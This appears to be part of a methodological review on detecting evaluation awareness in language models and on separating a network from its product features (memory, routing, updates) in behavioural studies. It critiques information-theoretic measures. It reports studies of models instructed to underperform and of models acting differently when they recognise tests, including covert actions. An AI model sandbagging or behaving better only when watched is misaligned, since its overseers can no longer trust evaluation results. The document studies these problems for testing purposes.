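If a system behaves differently because it recognises a test, steering it towards "real use" should change that behaviour. When Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to restore the lost accuracy.

- Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of it.
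- Adding a sentence to the prompt about being deployed recovered 83%.
- Directions from a separate tool that splits activations into labelled features recovered up to 25%.
- One of these features, meant as an unrelated control, stood for Japanese emoticons and recovered about 22%.

Given the emoticon result, the 25% is weak evidence that recognising the test played a part. The researchers suggest that Llama didn't use its representation of evaluation to underperform here, which is plausible because the prompt had told it to underperform.

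Steering can more easily affect whether a model mentions evaluation. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards "evaluation", the average score on their 0–3 scale rose by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. But the steering direction came from prompts that contained words about evaluation, so it may simply make the model more likely to write such words. At some strengths, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers.

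Besides running the usual steering controls, the tester should measure an outcome that doesn't involve the system talking about tests, such as how often it takes a forbidden shortcut.

A direction can also steer recognition even when it is poor at detecting it. Donnelly and colleagues tested the same kind of direction as Heidari and colleagues. As a probe, it performed near chance on three of their four sets. Steering along it towards "evaluation" still raised the symbol's frequency on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered the frequency on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%.

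### From recognition to behaviour in use

Suppose a system treats a share *t* of tests as tests, and also a share *f* of real conversations. It misbehaves at rate *b*₁ when it treats the situation as a test and *b*₀ when it doesn't. If the tests and the real conversations offer the same opportunities to misbehave,

rate in use − rate in tests = (t − f)(b₀ − b₁).

With invented values of t = 80%, f = 20%, b₀ = 10% and b₁ = 2%, the system misbehaves in 3.6% of tests and 8.4% of real conversations. If b₀ and b₁ were equal, the two rates would match even if the system recognised every test.

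Classification, counts and probes provide evidence only about *t* and *f*. A positive result therefore shows that the system could behave differently in use, but not that it does. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned evaluation so often. That was a cautious response to a high *t* when nobody knew the difference between *b*₀ and *b*₁.

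To estimate that difference, the tester has to change whether the system treats a scenario as a test while keeping the scenario the same. Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't isn't enough, because a blatantly artificial scenario may cause both the mention and the caution. Researchers have instead added or removed remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning, with mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that this changed how often models took covert actions, and Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found little or no effect on open models' answers.

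The difference can also be negative. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. The test would then overstate how often the model misbehaves in use.

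## Separate the model from the product around it in deployed systems

A deployed system's hidden instructions, stored memory, search and tools can each produce behaviour that looks like evidence of a user model or a world model inside the network. Routing between several networks, product updates and random sampling can do the same.

| Part of the product | False result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The network seems to infer a fact that the product gave it | Send the same request through the developers' interface, with instructions the tester wrote |
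| Stored memory | An old note looks like an inference from the current conversation | Start with empty memory, then add one known note |
| Search | The network seems to know something it has just looked up | Turn search off, or ask about invented people and places |
| Tools | A program's calculation looks like the network's own | Turn tools off, or read the log of tool calls |
| Routing between models | Two kinds of user get different answers because different networks served them | Fix the model, or record which one answered |
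| Silent updates | A change in the product looks like a response to the user | Run the conditions in random order and repeat a fixed set of requests |
| Random sampling | Chance variation looks like a response to a cue | Repeat each request many times |

### Documented cases

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes how stored memory spoiled an experiment after OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats. He gave ChatGPT an ambiguous photo of his neighbourhood to see whether it could work out the location, then realised that it could tell where he lived from earlier chats. He had to run the whole experiment again. When he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, the picture also included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives, though his request hadn't mentioned it.

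Willison got ChatGPT to print the summary it receives at the start of each new chat. Besides his interests, the summary listed his country, phone model, local hour, subscription plan and average message length. If ChatGPT wrote him long replies, it might have been responding to the listed message length rather than to anything it had inferred from his writing. A guess about his income could also draw on his phone model and subscription plan.

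These printouts can contain mistakes. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on a security blog, reports that ChatGPT sometimes listed items from other sections of its instructions as saved memories. To check a printout, a tester can save one unusual note and see whether it appears in the same place in several new chats.

The notes can also change during a study. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes how OpenAI's Dreaming system might rewrite "going to Singapore in July" as "went to Singapore in July 2026". A tester should copy the visible notes before and after each session. Even if the copies match, the memory may have changed, because users can't see all of it, as OpenAI admits.

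Claude's memory was easier to track when Willison examined it later in 2025. Claude searched past chats with two tools, and he could see each time it used them. Discarding every chat in which Claude used these tools would bias the comparison if some cues made Claude search more often. Turning the feature off for all chats avoids that problem.

Willison's printout from ChatGPT also shows that at least five models had answered his chats, although he may have chosen most of them himself. Some products choose the model automatically. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT's automatic model selector had failed for part of GPT-5's launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Automatic selection can also make a product appear to model its users. If a product sends messages with medical terms to a larger network that writes longer sentences, nurses will tend to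 get more technical answers even if neither network represents the user.

An update can have a similar effect. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. If a tester had run all the chats without a cue before the update and all the chats with a cue after it, the update alone could have caused the difference between them. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) recommends recording the model's name, the date and the full prompts, and repeating a fixed set of tests to detect changes. It also recommends repeating studies on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. Results from an open model are easier to reproduce, but it may behave differently from the model in the product.

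Random sampling is the easiest confound to deal with. If a chatbot gives beginner-level answers to 30% of identical requests, two answers to the same request will differ in level 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). *AI Behavioral Science* therefore recommends reporting the distribution of answers, the number of repeats and the sampling temperature, which controls randomness. It also recommends testing many wordings, because repeating one prompt doesn't show how much the result depends on its phrasing.

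### A two-by-two test of cue and memory

To understand both the network and the product, a tester can switch one feature on and off and separately vary what the user writes.

Suppose the request is for help reading a file in Python, a programming language. The cue is an extra sentence, "I'm still not sure what a loop is." The stored note is "User is learning Python", one of the examples given by Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*. The tester runs 200 new chats for each combination, and a rater who doesn't know which combination produced an answer decides whether it is written for a novice. These are invented results:

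| Share of novice-level answers | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 30% | 60% |
| Cue | 55% | 65% |

With memory off, the cue raises the share by 25 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The effect is therefore more than five standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 34 points.

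With memory on, the same cue adds only 5 points, also with a standard error of 4.8, so its true effect could be zero. A tester who left memory on throughout might conclude that the network ignores the cue. The cue effect is 20 points smaller with memory on, and this difference has a standard error of 6.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the two effects added up, the share with both would be 85%. The actual share may be lower because the note and the cue give the network much the same information. Or the chatbot may rarely write at novice level for this request, whatever information it has about the user. The tester can check this second explanation by explicitly asking for a beginner's explanation. If the share then rises to 95%, the second explanation fails.

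The note's effect is larger than the cue's, at 30 points, but the network may only be reading a label, since it receives the words "User is learning Python" and doesn't have to infer anything. If anything was inferred, that happened when the product wrote the note, perhaps using a different network. The user may instead have asked the product to remember the fact.

The deployed system still has a user model by the definition used here, because the note represents a fact about the user and the answers depend on it. But the memory effect doesn't show that the network can infer a user's experience on its own.

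Two extra conditions would help explain the effect:

- Put the sentence "User is learning Python" into the instructions through the developers' interface, with no stored memory. If about 60% of answers are again at novice level, the sentence is enough to explain the effect.
- Replace the label with evidence, such as an earlier question about what the "print" command does. If the share stays well above 30%, the network is responding to something other than the label.

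Both the second result and the original cue effect could still be reactions to particular words. Matched requests with different cues can test for that.

The standard error of 4.8 points assumes the chats are independent. With memory on, one chat can change the notes the next one receives, so a cue might leak into the no-cue condition. The tester should use separate accounts for each condition, restore the original notes before every chat, and run the conditions in random order. Accounts can also differ. If each condition used ten accounts with 20 chats each, and answers from the same account had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be √(1 + 19 × 0.1) = 1.7 times as large, or about 8.1 points.

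### When users adapt to the system

In ordinary use, people also respond to what the chatbot writes, so a chatbot's style can match its user's without either needing a model of the other. Suppose a chatbot chooses technical or plain language at random, with equal probability, for its first answer. The user copies that style, and the chatbot's next answer copies the user's. If both copy perfectly, the user's wording provides 1 bit of information about the style of the next answer. But that style provides 0 bits about whether the user has medical training, because the chatbot first chose it at random.

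Stored memory can make such an accident permanent. A chatbot might happen to use Python in an example and the user ask several questions about it. The product then stores "User is learning Python" and keeps giving Python examples. The note may be true by then, but the product helped create the interest rather than detecting an existing one.

To break the loop within a conversation, the tester can script messages that stay the same whatever the chatbot answers, or send a real user's messages to a new copy of the chatbot. The messages should make sense on their own, since a reply such as "try the second option" may not fit the new answers.

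Testing for adaptation over several weeks needs a different control. A user may learn to write "keep it short", so the answers get shorter even if the system has learned nothing about the user. Each week, the tester can send the same fixed request from the user's account and from a new account with no history.

- If only the answers to the user's own messages change, the user's writing is probably responsible.
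- If the answers to the fixed request change on the user's account but not on the new one, stored memory is the likely cause.
- If they change on both accounts, the product has probably been updated.

### Bipredictability

Some researchers try to measure the whole loop between a system and its surroundings without looking inside the system. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, propose a measure called *bipredictability*. For an observation S, an action A and the outcome S′, it is

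P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

The numerator is the number of bits that the observation and action together provide about the outcome. It can't exceed either H(S′) or H(S) + H(A). Since the smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum, P can't exceed 0.5.

Hafez and colleagues measured P for 21 agents they had trained to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. P averaged 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.02. They then introduced eight disturbances, such as stronger gravity and noisier sensors, in 168 trials. Their monitor raised an alarm if P or any of three related quantities moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average. It detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% when they applied the same rule to the agents' reward.

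This comparison favours the monitor because it had four chances to raise an alarm and the reward had only one. P alone detected 73.2%, a fairer figure to compare with 44.0%.

False alarms may also account for some of the detections. Each trial had roughly 710 overlapping time windows after the disturbance began, covering about as much time as 120 non-overlapping ones. If the readings followed a normal distribution, a signal would cross the threshold by chance in 0.27% of windows. Over 120 independent windows, one signal would raise at least one false alarm 28% of the time, and four independent signals would do so 73% of the time. These figures are rough because the windows overlap and the four signals are related. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a separate test for false alarms, which would require leaving some agents undisturbed and counting the alarms.

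The researchers hope the related quantities will also show what went wrong. One of these is ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′), which averaged −0.56. By this formula, a negative value means that predicting the outcome leaves less uncertainty than working backwards from it, but the paper says it leaves more.

#### The dialogue study

*Bi-Predictability* (Hafez and Nazeri, 2026) applied the measure to about 4,500 turns of conversation between language models. Llama 3.1 8B played a student, and three other models played teachers. S was the conversation so far, A was the student's reply and S′ was the teacher's next message. The researchers calculated P from token frequencies, without using the tokens' meaning. In undisturbed conversations, P averaged 0.275.

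They then inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks. P changed significantly in all nine combinations of disturbance and teacher. A standard measure of sentence similarity and a language model acting as judge also detected the disturbance in all nine, so the study gives no evidence that P is more sensitive, though P takes less computation. Each comparison pooled five disturbed turns, so the result doesn't show how reliably P would detect a single one.

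P was significantly correlated with sentence similarity in 29 of 34 conditions and with the judge's quality scores in 15. Hafez and Nazeri conclude that the structure of a conversation is largely independent of its quality. But at their 5% significance threshold, chance would produce only about two significant correlations in 34, so P does seem to be related to quality. The counts don't show how strong the correlations were.

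#### Why P isn't evidence of a model

Suppose the observation is a fair coin flip, and the action and outcome both copy it. Each of the three has an entropy of 1 bit, and the observation and action remove the whole bit of uncertainty about the outcome. P is therefore

1 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3.

P would be 1/3 for a switch wired to two lamps if someone set the switch by flipping a coin and treated one lamp as the action and the other as the outcome. The simulated robots scored almost exactly the same, yet the circuit has no model of anything. P would also be 1/3 if the outcome copied the observation and the action was a separate coin flip that had no effect.

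*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between 0.33 and 0.5 to agency, because actions that depend on observations use up some of the available information. It compares the robots with a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions and scored about 0.48. But the formula for the pendulum has no H(A) in the denominator. If someone recorded the pendulum's state a second time and called it the action, the numerator would stay the same and the denominator would grow by half, so P would fall to 0.32 without any change in the pendulum. The difference between the pendulum and the robots is therefore weak evidence that P detects agency.

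The score also depends on how finely the researcher records each variable. If the observation, action and outcome are identical and each contains 2 bits, P is 2/6, or 0.33. Recording only 1 bit of the action raises P to 2/5, or 0.40. Hafez and colleagues divided each of the robot's readings into three levels and left a systematic test of other choices to future work.

Everyone who wrote the robot and dialogue papers works at one company, Semarx Research LLC, and the studies the papers cite from other domains come from the same group. The papers also propose a monitoring system based on P, so independent replication would be especially useful.

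A later version of the dialogue paper uses a measure that isolates the action's contribution:

ε = I(A; S′ | S) / H(S′ | S).

Some uncertainty may remain once the observation is known, and ε is the share of it that the action removes. In the coin example, none remains, so ε is undefined and the action isn't counted as contributing. The researchers compare each value with results from shuffled actions and make no causal claims. In simulations where the action did contribute, the test detected this in only 14% to 24% of records with 23 to 39 steps, but in all records with 800 steps. Failing to find an effect in a short chat is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

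Unlike R, neither measure includes the system's internal state, so neither can show that the state represents the user or the environment. A tester could still use P to monitor a deployed product. If P changed suddenly, the tester could rerun a fixed set of requests to check for an update or a change in routing.

### Semantic transfer entropy

P doesn't distinguish a user who follows the chatbot from a chatbot that follows the user. *Semantic transfer entropy* is designed to measure each direction separately. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, define the transfer from a source Y to a target X as the average of

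log₂ p(X | X⁻, Y⁻, Z⁻) − log₂ p(X | X⁻, Z⁻).

X is the target's next message, and X⁻, Y⁻ and Z⁻ are the earlier messages from the target, the source and everyone else. If the source's messages raise the probability of the target's next word from 1/8 to 1/2, they contribute 2 bits for that word.

A separate language model supplies the probabilities. The researchers run it once normally and once while blocking its access to the source's messages as it predicts the target's reply. Blocking even irrelevant text might make the predictions worse, so blocking an equally long irrelevant passage would be a useful control.

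Goodall and colleagues tested the measure on 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The transfer from persuader to listener averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction. In 133 therapy sessions, the transfer from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones. A large transfer therefore doesn't show that a speaker understands the other person well. Goodall and colleagues suggest that good therapists have less influence on what clients say because they follow the client's lead.

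For a chatbot's user model, the relevant information flow is from user to system, and the closest comparison here is the flow from client to therapist. Subtracting the reported differences between directions gives client-to-therapist averages of 0.30 bits in high-quality sessions and 0.19 in low-quality ones. This fits the idea that good therapists respond more to their clients, but the paper doesn't report whether the difference is significant. Even in the high-quality sessions, which the paper describes as client-driven, more information flowed from therapist to client than the other way.

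The measure has an advantage over P because it accounts for the target's earlier messages. But Goodall and colleagues warn that it can be interpreted causally only if no hidden factor influences both speakers. Stored memory can be such a factor. Willison's stored summary recorded that he likes pelicans. If he mentioned pelicans and ChatGPT then did too, his message would help predict the answer, even if the summary alone would have led ChatGPT to mention them. A tester who has the summary can include its text in Z⁻.

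A system can also score high without modeling its user. If a user picks one of eight equally likely words and a program repeats it, the transfer from user to program is 3 bits. Goodall and colleagues suggest using the measure on conversations between people and AI, but their experiments didn't include any. Scores based on different language models aren't comparable, so every probability estimate would need to come from the same model.
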